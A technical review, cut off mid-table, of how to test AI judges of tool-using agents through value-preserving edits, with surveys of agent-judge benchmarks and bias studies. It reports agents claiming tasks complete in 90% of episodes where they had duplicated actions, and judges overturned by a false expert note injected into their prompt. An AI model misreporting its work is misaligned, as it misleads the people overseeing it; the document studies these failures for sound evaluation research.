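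The pilot study by Li and colleagues suggests that this is common. In that study, 95% of failed runs were still unrecoverable one step back, and 76% were still unrecoverable four steps back. If going further back never makes recovery harder, only 24% of the failed runs had a realistic chance of recovery at any point in their last four steps. But the paper does not describe how the researchers tested recoverability, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for the agent. A run on such a task would look unrecoverable however far back one went, even if none of its steps had delayed consequences.

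Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided this problem by using only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that fixes bugs in real software projects. For 47 failed runs, the researchers rebuilt the environment at various steps, restarted the agent from each one, and counted how often it succeeded. This took 15,576 restarts, about 330 per run.

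In a failed run, the value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0, so the drops minus any recoveries must add up to the starting value. If the agent solves a task 60% of the time, a failed run loses a net 0.60, and the curve of measured values shows where. The researchers also located a point of no return in each run, after which they could be fairly confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

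Shen and colleagues then had four OpenAI models read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Of the models' 162 marks, 43 came after the point of no return, when the run was already almost certain to fail. A human annotator with a software background placed 10 of 23 marks after that point. Shen and colleagues suggest that readers notice symptoms, such as an error message, and miss the earlier decision that caused them. That can't be the full explanation, since 67 of the models' marks came before the largest drop in value. Even with hindsight and a full transcript, neither the models nor the annotator could reliably find the damaging step, and a judge that scores steps as they happen has even less information.

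Delay also makes it harder for the tester to check whether an edit to a tool call is harmless. Even if the original and edited calls return the same output, the edit may still cause a failure later in the task. To learn whether the value changed, the tester has to run the task to the end many times from both versions.

The number of steps left matters too, because Shen and colleagues define value relative to the agent's remaining budget. Their agent had 100 steps in total, and 8% of its ordinary runs hit that limit. Inserting a harmless status check barely affects value at step 10, but at step 99 it could use up the agent's last chance to submit its work.

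### Who continues, and what counts as success

So far the refund example has assumed an agent that knows what to do with the result of a check. As with any step, the value changes if a weaker agent takes over. In a mathematical example from *$V_0$* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion reach the same correct intermediate result, but only the larger one goes on to get the right answer.

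With tools, the continuing agent can also do damage. In Li's tests, when a lookup would have shown that an operation had gone through, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes and the weaker ones in 18%. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the weaker and faster models created markedly more duplicates, while the strongest were unaffected. The same edit therefore preserved value under one continuation policy and changed it under another. A tester who checks an edit with a strong agent and then uses it to test a judge of a weak agent's work will misread the results.

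The other choice is what to count as success. Li scores each episode in two ways. Under the looser measure, the task succeeds if all the required effects are in place at the end and no unrelated record has been damaged. The stricter measure fails any episode in which an effect happened more often than required, even if the agent later reversed it. A double refund can pass the looser measure but always fails the stricter one. Zhu and colleagues separate reaching the goal from obeying the rules of the task, and in some of their tasks a duplicate breaks the rules without affecting the goal. Wang separates reaching the requested state from acting correctly, so an agent that rightly refuses to proceed can count as correct without completing anything.

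The agent's own account is a poor substitute for any of these. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had created a duplicate. Sah and colleagues note that a benchmark that checks only the final answer may pass an agent that repeated a payment and fail one that safely stopped.

The effect of this choice on the refund example is easy to calculate. Suppose that a run with one refund earns a reward of 1, and a run with two earns 1 − c, where c is the penalty for the duplicate. A blind retry is then worth 1 − pc, a retry with the original key is worth 1, and adding the key changes the value by

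ΔQ = pc

Let p be 0.6 again, and suppose a judge's score rises by 0.30 when the key is added. If the success measure ignores duplicates, c is 0, the value has not changed, and the whole 0.30 is bias. If a duplicate halves the reward, the value has risen by 0.30, so the judge's score has risen by the right amount. If a duplicate counts as complete failure, the value has risen by 0.60, and the judge's score has risen by only half as much as it should.

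## Which changes to a tool call leave its value unchanged?

Adding an idempotency key to the refund call raised the call's value by 0.60, even though the edit seemed to change only its form. A tester who wants a value-preserving edit must therefore check that the new call is worth as much as the old one before looking at any judge's score. Rollouts from both versions can test this, but they take a lot of compute and never prove exact equality. Working out what each call does often takes less effort and gives a more certain answer.

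### A sufficient condition

Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call by the action, the response, and the state of the world before and after. For step value, the cost of the call also matters, meaning the steps, time and money it uses up. Two actions a and a′ from the same full state s, with the same history h, have equal value if

P(s′, o, c | s, a) = P(s′, o, c | s, a′)

and if the continuation policy does not react to the difference in wording. Here s′ is the next state, o is the returned output and c is the cost. The full state includes everything hidden from the trajectory.

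The condition works because the value of a call is an average over what the call might lead to:

Q(s, h, a) = Σ P(s′, o, c | s, a) × V(s′, h + a + o, c)

V is the chance that the agent succeeds from that point with its remaining budget. If the probabilities match and the agent behaves the same way after either call, every term in the sum matches too.

The joint distribution of state, output and cost has to match, not just the distribution of each one. Suppose two booking tools each book a seat with probability 0.5. The first always reports the outcome correctly, while the second reports success or failure at random with equal probability. Both report success half the time, but an agent can tell whether to try again only from the first tool's report.

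The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Calls that book two different flights lead to different bookings, but both may have a value of 1 if either flight suits the traveller. The condition can't establish that these values are equal, because that depends on what the traveller wants.

*More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses a simpler rule for sequences of actions. Two sequences are equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next state, and equivalent in general if this holds at every state. Going left then right usually leads to the same place as going right then left. But if there is a wall immediately to the left, the first sequence ends one step to the right and the second ends at the start. Equivalence at one saved state is enough for a perturbation test, but the tester has to check it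 again before reusing the edit at another state.

### The agent reads its own calls

That simpler rule assumes an agent that looks only at the current state. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that a language model's next action depends on its whole history. That history includes the agent's own earlier calls, so two differently worded calls leave the agent with different histories even when they have the same effect on the environment.

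Different histories are harmless if they lead to the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, bisimulation formalises this idea by treating two states as equivalent if they give the same reward and lead to equivalent states. For a tool call, this means that the agent must act the same way at every later step.

There is good evidence that agents follow text presented as their own. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models paired histories in which a file was either locked or unlocked. With their own reasoning, the models never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version instead, they moved the locked file in 43 of 114 and 41 of 104 pairs. Swapping the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed whether they moved the file in at most two pairs.

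These swaps changed the content of the reasoning as well as its wording, so they overstate the risk from a cosmetic edit. Changing only the explicit statements about the lock altered the model's action in just one pair.

Wording can affect whether an agent succeeds even when the goal stays the same. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) altered task descriptions in ways that should not change the right outcome. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, succeeded in 96.9% of episodes with the original descriptions and 88.1% with the altered ones. The altered versions also contained irrelevant details and corrections, so rewording alone may account for only part of the drop.

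An edit that makes a call look like a mistake could also lead the agent to make more mistakes later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them. Gemma3 12B executed a long task correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. So a misspelled argument that the tool silently corrects might still lower the agent's chance of success.

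A tester who controls the agent's software can prevent some of these reactions by having it store every call in one standard form, with dates in one format and arguments in alphabetical order. The agent then continues from identical text, and only the judge's input varies. The agent has to run this way throughout the test.

### Reads in either order

Suppose a customer wants to return some boots. In one version, the agent looks up the order and then the return policy, and in the other it looks up the policy first. Neither lookup changes anything or depends on the other's result. If nobody else changes the data in between, the agent ends up with the same state, the same two outputs and the same number of steps.

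It is fair to compare the judge's scores only after both lookups. After the first lookup, the agent has different information in the two versions, so their true values may differ.

Swapping two lookups changes the order of their outputs in the agent's context, even after both have run. In a secondary test, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered the turns of synthetic dialogues and found that the answers changed in 8.5% to 18.5% of cases, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The effect is probably smaller for two short lookups, but the tester should measure it with the agent that continues the task.

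Some lookups also change state. Opening an email may mark it as read, and a flight search may start a ten-minute limit on the quoted price. Other lookups must happen in a set order. If the agent must verify a caller's identity before opening an account record, swapping the two lookups breaks the rule, although the database ends up the same. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes auditing an agent's reads for privacy and authorization.

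### Repeating a call

A call is idempotent if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. Moving a meeting to 3 pm is idempotent, while sending an email is not.

Repeating an idempotent call still fails the strict condition, because it uses an extra step and often returns a different response. A second call to cancel an order might return an "already cancelled" error, which the agent may try to fix. The repeat preserves value only if the agent has enough steps left and the extra message does not disrupt its later actions.

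Repeating a call that sets a meeting to 3 pm can also undo a change made between the two calls. If a colleague has moved the meeting to 4 pm, the repeat moves it back. Even if nobody has moved the meeting, a calendar that emails all attendees at every update will send them a second message, so the call is idempotent only in its effect on the calendar's contents.

### Swapping two changes

Two calls commute if they lead to the same state in either order. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give two examples of how this differs from idempotence. Increments to a counter commute, but repeating one changes the total. Deleting a record is idempotent, but it does not commute with recreating the record, since the order determines whether the record exists at the end. They also note that commuting is a property of a pair of calls and often depends on the state.

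Take a $100 order, a coupon for 10% off and a $5 credit. If the agent applies the coupon first, the price falls to $90 and then to $85.00. If it applies the credit first, the price falls to $95 and then to $85.50. For a coupon rate r and a credit of k dollars, the difference is

(P − k)(1 − r) − [P(1 − r) − k] = rk

which is 0.10 × $5 = $0.50, whatever the original price P.

The final states differ, so the sufficient condition does not apply. Whether the values differ depends on the task. If the customer only asked for both discounts, either sequence succeeds. If the customer asked for the lowest possible price, or has exactly $85.25 on a gift card, the coupon-first sequence has value 1 and the other has value 0, assuming the agent can't undo the discounts.

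The answer also depends on the shop's software. Some shops might calculate every discount from the list price, which would make the total $85.00 in either order. The two calls would be identical in both kinds of shop. Even when the totals match, the agent sees an intermediate price of $90 in one version and $95 in the other.

Changing the sequence in which an agent applies two fixed credits can leave the total the same but change the balance left on each credit. On a $200 purchase, credits of $60 and $50 are both used up, so the sequence doesn't matter. On a $100 purchase, the total is zero either way, but $10 remains on whichever credit the agent applied second. If that credit expires tonight, the customer could lose the $10.

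### Changing the format or the tool

Changing an argument's format is the easiest edit to verify. Most tools convert the text of a call into an internal request before acting on it. If the original and edited calls produce the same internal request, the tool's later behavior has the same distribution, and the only remaining check is whether the agent reacts differently to the edit. Reordering named arguments normally leaves the internal request unchanged.

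Reformatting a date or number can change its value. A tool might accept both "2026-03-04" and "03/04/2026" but read the second as 4 March or 3 April, depending on the country. A time without a time zone can shift by hours, and removing a leading zero can make an account number invalid. If the tool rejects the new format, the agent loses at least one step. The tester should therefore compare how the tool parsed each call, not just check that it accepted both.

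Switching to a tool that seems equivalent is riskier, because the two tools have to match in their effects, outputs and costs. For example, grep and ripgrep both search files for text, but by default ripgrep skips hidden files and files that Git is set to ignore. If the setting an agent needs is in a hidden file, only grep finds it. Marking a meeting as cancelled and deleting it may both free the time slot, but perhaps only one notifies the guests.

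### Declaring what each tool does

Checking each edit by hand is slow. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, instead attach a short declaration to every tool. Their simulated office in the EffectWorld test environment has 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. Each declaration gives the tool's effect, whether it is idempotent, and its footprints (lists of the data it reads and writes). An optimizer program then uses the declarations to shorten wasteful trajectories.

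| Effect | What the call does | Example | What the optimizer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Remove it if the result is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Remove it if it repeats an earlier read with no relevant write in between, or if nothing later uses the result |
| Write | Makes a change that a later call can correct | Move a meeting | Merge several into one batch call, but never drop one or move it past a user's confirmation |
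| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | The same as for a write |

Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write actions from destructive ones by their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but they count it as destructive because the recipients have read it.

Footprints show which calls can affect each other. Two calls conflict if one writes data that the other reads or writes. For example, the tool for updating an event conflicts with the tool for finding events, because the first reads and writes one event and the second reads all of them. When the optimizer does not yet know an argument's value, it assumes the call could access any matching item.

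The lookups of the boots order and the return policy don't conflict, so swapping them can't change the resulting state if the declarations are accurate. The coupon and credit calls conflict because they both write to the same order. A conflict means only that the declarations aren't enough to prove that two calls are safe to swap. Some conflicting calls still commute, such as two increments to the same counter.

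The optimizer replays each shortened trajectory and accepts the change only if the replay reaches the same final state with no new tool errors. On one test set, it cut every deliberately wasteful trajectory to the number of calls in the best plan, reducing the average from 4.52 calls per task to 2.11.

Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge that this replay checks the recorded run and does not prove equality for all states. It also repeats the agent's original calls, so it can't show what a live agent would do after the edit. A read whose result went unused in one run might have been useful in the next. Declarations and replay can therefore support the part of the sufficient condition about the environment, but they don't test how the agent would react.

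Judging whether an edit is harmless also depends on accurate declarations of what data each call touches and what kind of effect it has. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for grouping an agent's tool calls into transactions, tests what happens when these declarations are wrong. Understating the data that calls touched led to 66 violations of the required conditions in 200 trials. Putting calls in the wrong effect class let 17 irreversible effects through. Overstating the data that calls touched caused neither problem. When a tester is unsure what data a call touches, it is safer to declare too much, which may rule out some harmless edits but won't let a harmful one pass as harmless.

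Most real tools come with much less information. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or able to interact with outside systems, but these labels are optional and unenforced. It has no label for calls that commute. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026. One publisher had supplied 45% of these tools, and 47.2% of the rest had no labels. Testers will usually have to write their own declarations, though Kovalenko and Redchych's format needs only an effect, a flag and a footprint pattern for each tool.

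### Similar calls and matching final states

Some projects use looser rules for deciding that two actions are the same. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, compare coding agents' trajectories with a map of successful solutions to the same task. To build the map, their software merges actions that appear equivalent. It tries four rules in order and stops at the first match, giving each match a confidence value:

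- The actions have identical content (1.0).
- They target the same function, class or module (0.90).
- They read or edit line ranges that overlap by at least 30% (0.80 to 0.95).
- They are terminal commands of the same type, and their Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct words that appear in both, is above 0.5 (0.70 to 0.85).

These rules make sense for recognizing that two agents followed a similar strategy, but they can't establish that two calls have equal value. A correct fix and a harmful edit to the same function match under the second rule. The commands "grep -n timeout client.py" and "grep -n retries client.py" search for different terms but can match under the fourth, because they share three of five distinct words, for a similarity of 0.6. The confidence values indicate how strong a match is, not how probable it is that two calls have the same effect.

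Abichandani and colleagues use a language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, and they count two actions as equivalent if each implies the other. This method can recognize two phrasings of the same request, but it compares descriptions of the calls rather than what the calls did.

Comparing final states is stronger because it checks the environment. Gupta's tests do this when the task description is altered. The agent may take different steps, but it has to meet the same goal. In the travel tasks, for instance, the software checks that a particular reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. On its own, that check would also pass an agent that had booked a second, unwanted flight.

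Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, a method for training tool-using agents, apply a stricter test. They replay a reference solution and compare its final state with the agent's, so an extra booking in the database would count as a failure. The agent must also have made every essential call in the reference solution with the correct parameters. Its reward is

R = R(state) × R(action)

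where each factor is 1 if the agent passes that check and 0 otherwise.

Even when the final states match exactly, the comparison can miss effects that occurred along the way. If an agent makes a private file public and then private again, the final state is unchanged, but someone may have copied the file in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar case in which a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. The comparison also misses sent messages if the compared state does not include them. The check on essential calls doesn't catch these cases, because it looks for missing calls and not for harmful extra ones.

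That check can also reject a harmless edit. If the reference solution deletes a file with one tool and the agent gets exactly the same result with another, the essential call is missing, so under this reward the change of tool lowers the value from 1 to 0. When the success check covers the list of calls as well as the final state, the sufficient condition must therefore also require that the check treat both versions alike.

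A tester can catch many temporary effects by recording every change and outgoing message during both runs, then comparing the two records in full. If the original run sent one email and the edited run sent two, the edit fails the test, even if both mailboxes are empty at the end.

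## What do benchmarks of agent reward models measure?

Most tests of agent judges measure how often a judge agrees with labels that people or programs have given to agents' unedited work. The labels may apply to whole trajectories, single steps or pairs of alternative actions. All of these labels relate to step value, but none of them measures it.

### Whole trajectories

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues released AgentRewardBench in April 2025 to test judges of web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. It contains 1,302 trajectories by four agent models on five sets of tasks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Experts reviewed every trajectory and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had repeated actions needlessly. AgentRewardBench compares the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with these labels.

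The 12 judges were scored on precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that had actually succeeded, and recall, the share of all successful runs that it passed. None got above 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. This result is for models from early 2025.

The task sets also come with rule-based checks, which are programs that look for an expected answer or final state. These had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they missed almost half of the real successes. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the reported success rate to the true one:

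0.559 / 0.838 = 0.67

If agents really completed 30% of the tasks, the checks would mark 20% as completed. A perturbation test has the same problem when its rollouts rely on such a check. Ignoring false passes, a fall in step value from 0.60 to 0.30 would be measured as a fall from 0.34 to 0.17, and a judge that estimated the true change exactly would seem to overestimate it.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that overall agreement matters less than a judge's false-pass rate, the share of failed runs it passes. A false pass certifies a broken agent, which is worse than the retry users face when a judge fails a good run.

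Judges soon got past 70% precision. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, a judging method that reads the screenshots and the list of actions. On the same 1,302 trajectories, its precision was 73.7% when it ran on GPT-4o, 75.7% on a small specialized model and 82.0% on o4-mini, although the o4-mini version missed many successes.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran much newer models on 292 of the trajectories, 92 of them successes. The table includes Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that outputs a probability without writing text. The counts in the second column follow from the published percentages.

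| Judge | Real successes among the runs it passed | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 of 56 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 60 of 74 | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
| Kev-4B | 81 of 124 | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 |

AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. By that measure, Haiku and Kev-4B are about equally good at telling successes from failures. Their precision differs by more than 20 points because Haiku is far stricter about what it passes. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's passing mark until its precision was close to GPT-5.6's, its recall fell to 29.3%. So precision partly measures strictness. Strictness mostly doesn't affect the result of a perturbation test, because if a judge scores everything 0.1 too low, the error cancels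 when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

These newer scores have limits too. The judges saw no screenshots, read only the start of the agent's reasoning at each step, and saw the contents of only the final page. The scores also use the original trajectories, so they measure how well newer judges grade the older agents that produced them.

### Side effects are harder to see than success

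In an ablation by Lù and colleagues, one small judge had a precision of about 7% on side effects. Only 19 of the 292 trajectories in Subramanian's subset had side effects, so a judge that flagged trajectories at random would have had a precision of 6.5% there. If the full set has a similar share, the small judge did little better than guessing.

Newer judges still do poorly at detecting side effects. Subramanian reports that the general-purpose models had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 27% to 34% on side effects and 84% to 90% on needless repetition. The side-effect scores are rough because, with 19 cases, each case changes a judge's recall by about five points, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

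The likely reason is that the judge can see repetition in the list of actions, while an unwanted change to a record may be visible only on a page that the agent never reopened, and the judge saw just the last page. *AJ-Bench* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. On its 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, judges that could inspect the environment themselves consistently outperformed judges that only read the trajectory, which suggests that part of the problem is information missing from the trajectory.

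A run can fail without containing a faulty action. In an analysis of 100 failed runs by one web agent, *OpenWebRL* (2026) attributes 51% to problems with access or the environment and 40% to the agent's reasoning or its handling of the page. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having annotators record whether a phone task was achievable, alongside success, side effects and repetition. This separates impossible tasks from achievable tasks that the agent failed, but it does not give each action a value.

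Men, Jin and colleagues published a separate benchmark, Agent-RewardBench (with a hyphen), in 2025. It tests perception, planning and safety in reward models that handle images as well as text. The judge picks the better response in each of about 1,100 pairs. The pairs are static, so a judge can score well without any test of what either response would have done in a live environment. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, so readers who see "AgentRewardBench" in a paper should check which one it refers to.

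### Labels for single steps

*AgentProcessBench* moves from runs to steps. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, which included answering questions that need several lookups, researching on the web, calling functions and serving customers. People then labelled all 8,509 steps in the resulting 1,000 trajectories:

- +1 for a step that is correct and moves the task forward.
- 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.
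- −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or breaking a policy.

The zero label is for exploration. An agent has to try things to learn how an unfamiliar environment works, and a right-or-wrong label would penalize it for that.

Two people labelled each trajectory separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models as they worked, which might have swayed them. The researchers therefore had a different group label 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on 84.1% of steps. The researchers conclude that any bias is small, but the gap of five points between the two agreement rates, though also small, leaves room for some.

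These labels differ from step value. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's order, reads it carefully, notices that the name is wrong and goes back. Opening the order and reading it both get −1, although the agent may have been almost certain to finish the task all along.

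Even in successful runs, people marked 14.0% of the steps as incorrect on one set of question-answering tasks and 8.0% on the customer-service tasks. In failed function-calling runs, 64.3% of the steps were correct. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early and so had less time to make errors.

The best of the 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of trajectories. Step accuracy overstates the judges' skill because the labels are unbalanced. Based on the published shares, roughly 63% of all steps are labeled +1, so a judge that approved every step would score about that much, and eight of the 20 models scored less. On the function-calling tasks, approving every step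 would score about 77%. Only three models did better, one of them by less than a percentage point.

The two judges that the researchers examined most closely leaned towards approval, as process reward models do in mathematics. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked +1. The researchers say this is because the worth of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent either uses or ignores what it found. These judges could look ahead because they had the whole trajectory, but a judge that scores steps as they happen can't.

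Step labels can be useful even if they aren't values. In one test, judges chose the best of eight attempts at each web-research task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning picked a correct attempt for 56.6% of the tasks using only its verdicts on the final results, and for 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the step labels would have helped with a net four more tasks.

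### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Counsel* by having data scientists grade the judges' explanations. Three judges (GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the same model with high effort, and Qwen3-235B) went through the steps of customer-service and data-science agents and wrote a short critique wherever they saw an error. The data scientists marked each critique as right, right about the location but wrong about the reason, or a false alarm. The dataset covers 225 trajectories and 1,131 critiques.

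| Judge | Critiques | Right | Right place, wrong reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The abstract reports about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning for the strongest judge, slightly higher than these pooled counts give. Either way, about a quarter of each judge's critiques pointed to a real error but misdescribed it. A benchmark that compares only locations would count all of those critiques as correct.

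The annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged. This saved a lot of work, but it means nobody counted the errors that all three judges missed, so *Counsel* can measure precision but not recall. It can still compare the judges, since they read the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort and Qwen3-235B have similar precision, but the first found 362 real errors and the second found 216.

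Hindsight also affects the grades. Each judge saw the run only up to the step it was scoring, while the annotators could read to the end. A critique sensible at the time might look like a false alarm to an annotator who knows that the agent fixed the problem two steps later. The judges were also instructed to flag any inefficient or unnecessary step, so a critique can be correct even if the step it flags did not make failure more likely.

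### Pairs of actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the setting of a perturbation test. Each of its 984 items gives the judge a history, tool descriptions and two possible next actions, one labelled correct and the other incorrect. The judge has to pick the correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The tasks come from four existing tool-use benchmarks: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox.

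The researchers built the pairs in two ways. In offline sampling, they start from a reference solution to the task, stop at some step and ask a model what it would do next. If its action matches the reference action in tool name and main arguments, they discard the item. Otherwise they label the reference action correct and the model's action incorrect. They never execute the model's action. The environment continues along the reference solution, so there is no record of what the model's action would have returned or changed.

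For BFCL and ToolSandbox, the researchers used online sampling, in which a model attempts the whole task and they keep the failures. Another language model compares each failed run with the reference, identifies the first wrong step and writes a better action for it. The first model actually took the incorrect action, but the correct one is only a proposal.

Both methods can mislabel actions, as the researchers acknowledge. A reference solution is seldom the only way to do a task, and the model that reads the failed run can identify the wrong step as the error. So they used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three models classified it as better and dropped the pair if none did. People reviewed some of the pairs on which the models disagreed. In a random sample of 100 pairs that had been through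 this process, the labels matched human judgment 96% of the time. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

The next table gives the range of accuracy within each type of judge.

| Type of judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models (3) | 87–92% | 83–93% | 41–46% | 70–84% | 73–75% |
| Open general-purpose models (7) | 41–75% | 42–80% | 30–47% | 36–62% | 43–63% |
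| Process reward models for mathematics or web browsing (4) | 30–59% | 34–69% | 37–53% | 43–67% | 49–53% |
| Process reward models trained on tool calls (3) | 38–85% | 57–73% | 48–86% | 70–83% | 57–79% |

Process reward models for mathematics and web browsing did no better than chance on average, so whatever they learned about good steps does not carry over to tool calls. The highest average, 78.6%, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that Li, Yao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on other pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. But on GTA and ToolTalk, which it had not trained on, it scored 84.7% and 73.3%, and all three commercial models beat it.

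The BFCL results are strange because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped approve the labels, yet they picked the correct action in only 44.1% and 45.9% of the pairs. If every pair had been kept by unanimous vote, both models should have scored close to 100%. Perhaps many pairs had split votes, or perhaps the models answer differently when asked to confirm that one action is better than when asked to choose between two. If the second explanation is right, the vote is a weak check on the labels.

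### Reading an accuracy score

Accuracy on these benchmarks predicts how well a judge helps an agent choose among candidates. When Li, Yao and colleagues used various judges to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, the judges with higher benchmark accuracy improved the agent's results more, and those below 50% often made them worse. Benchmarks also reveal judges' common errors, such as overlooking side effects or approving too many steps, and they do so using mistakes that agents actually make, which artificial edits may not reproduce.

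Accuracy, like any agreement rate, does not show why a judge chooses one action over another. In one BFCL item, the user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The incorrect action calls the copy command with full file paths, which this version of the command does not accept. The correct action changes to the right folder first. The two calls differ in tool, arguments and length. A judge could choose correctly because it used the tool's description or because it favors short calls.

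A judge could even pick the correct action by recognizing where it came from. In the offline pairs, the correct action comes from a reference solution and the incorrect one from a model, while in the online pairs a model wrote both. Li, Yao and colleagues trained one of their judges only to reproduce the labels on BFCL and ToolSandbox pairs, and its accuracy on GTA fell from 63.5% to 38.1%, well below chance. They suspect that it had learned patterns specific to its training data. A cue to who wrote the action could be one such pattern, but we can't identify the pattern from the scores alone.

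Researchers can reduce this problem by balancing the pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) selects pairs of whole trajectories to control for difficulty and known biases. But balancing only covers the features that researchers thought to include, and the two trajectories in each pair still differ in many ways at once, unlike a trajectory and a copy of it with one planted fault.

The other difficulty is that the label "incorrect" is often a good sign that an action has lower value, but doesn't show how much lower. In *ToolPRMBench*, an action gets this label if it departs from a reference, or if a model reading a failed run attributed the failure to it, and the label then passed verification. An agent that makes the faulty copy call will probably get an error message, change folder and try again, which takes an extra step or two. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may be unable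 to recover it. Each pair counts equally towards accuracy, so a judge that is right about all the trivial errors and wrong about the few disastrous ones can still get a high score.

The choice of reference can change which judge ranks first. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges of tool calls with and without access to the correct answer. Among judges given the answer, QwQ-32B agreed best with a programmatic reference, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with people. Both rankings are valid measures of agreement, but neither measures how well a judge predicts whether the agent will finish its task.

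Answering that requires the results of both actions, but *ToolPRMBench* has at most one result for each pair, which is the reference action's in offline sampling and the rejected action's in online sampling. The only way to get the missing result is to restore the environment to the moment of the choice and run the other action.

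## Do verdicts move when nothing the agent did has changed?

A tester can check a judge for some biases without any new rollouts. They take a finished run, leave the trajectory and final environment unchanged, and edit something else the judge reads, such as a reviewer's note. The edit can't change whether the run succeeded, so the correct verdict stays the same.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used this design on written answers. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a line giving each text's "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prior score was included, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points. The added lines also described the text as a revised attempt, so the prior score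 may not account for the whole drop.

Those judges could only read, whereas a judge that can query the database or run the code has much less reason to rely on someone else's opinion.

### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could use tools to check the agent's work. The agent runs came from five datasets: database tasks, file tasks and web research from *AJ-Bench*; bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified; and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Programs supplied with the datasets determined whether each run had succeeded.

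Each judge assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. It stated that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge assessed the run three more times, and the researchers again took the majority. Their main measure is

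harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that become wrong with the note / all verdicts that were correct without it

There were only two possible verdicts, so the note was false exactly when the judge had been right. The table pools the published counts across datasets.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Harmful flip rate by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
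| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 of 979 | 287 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 36–48% |
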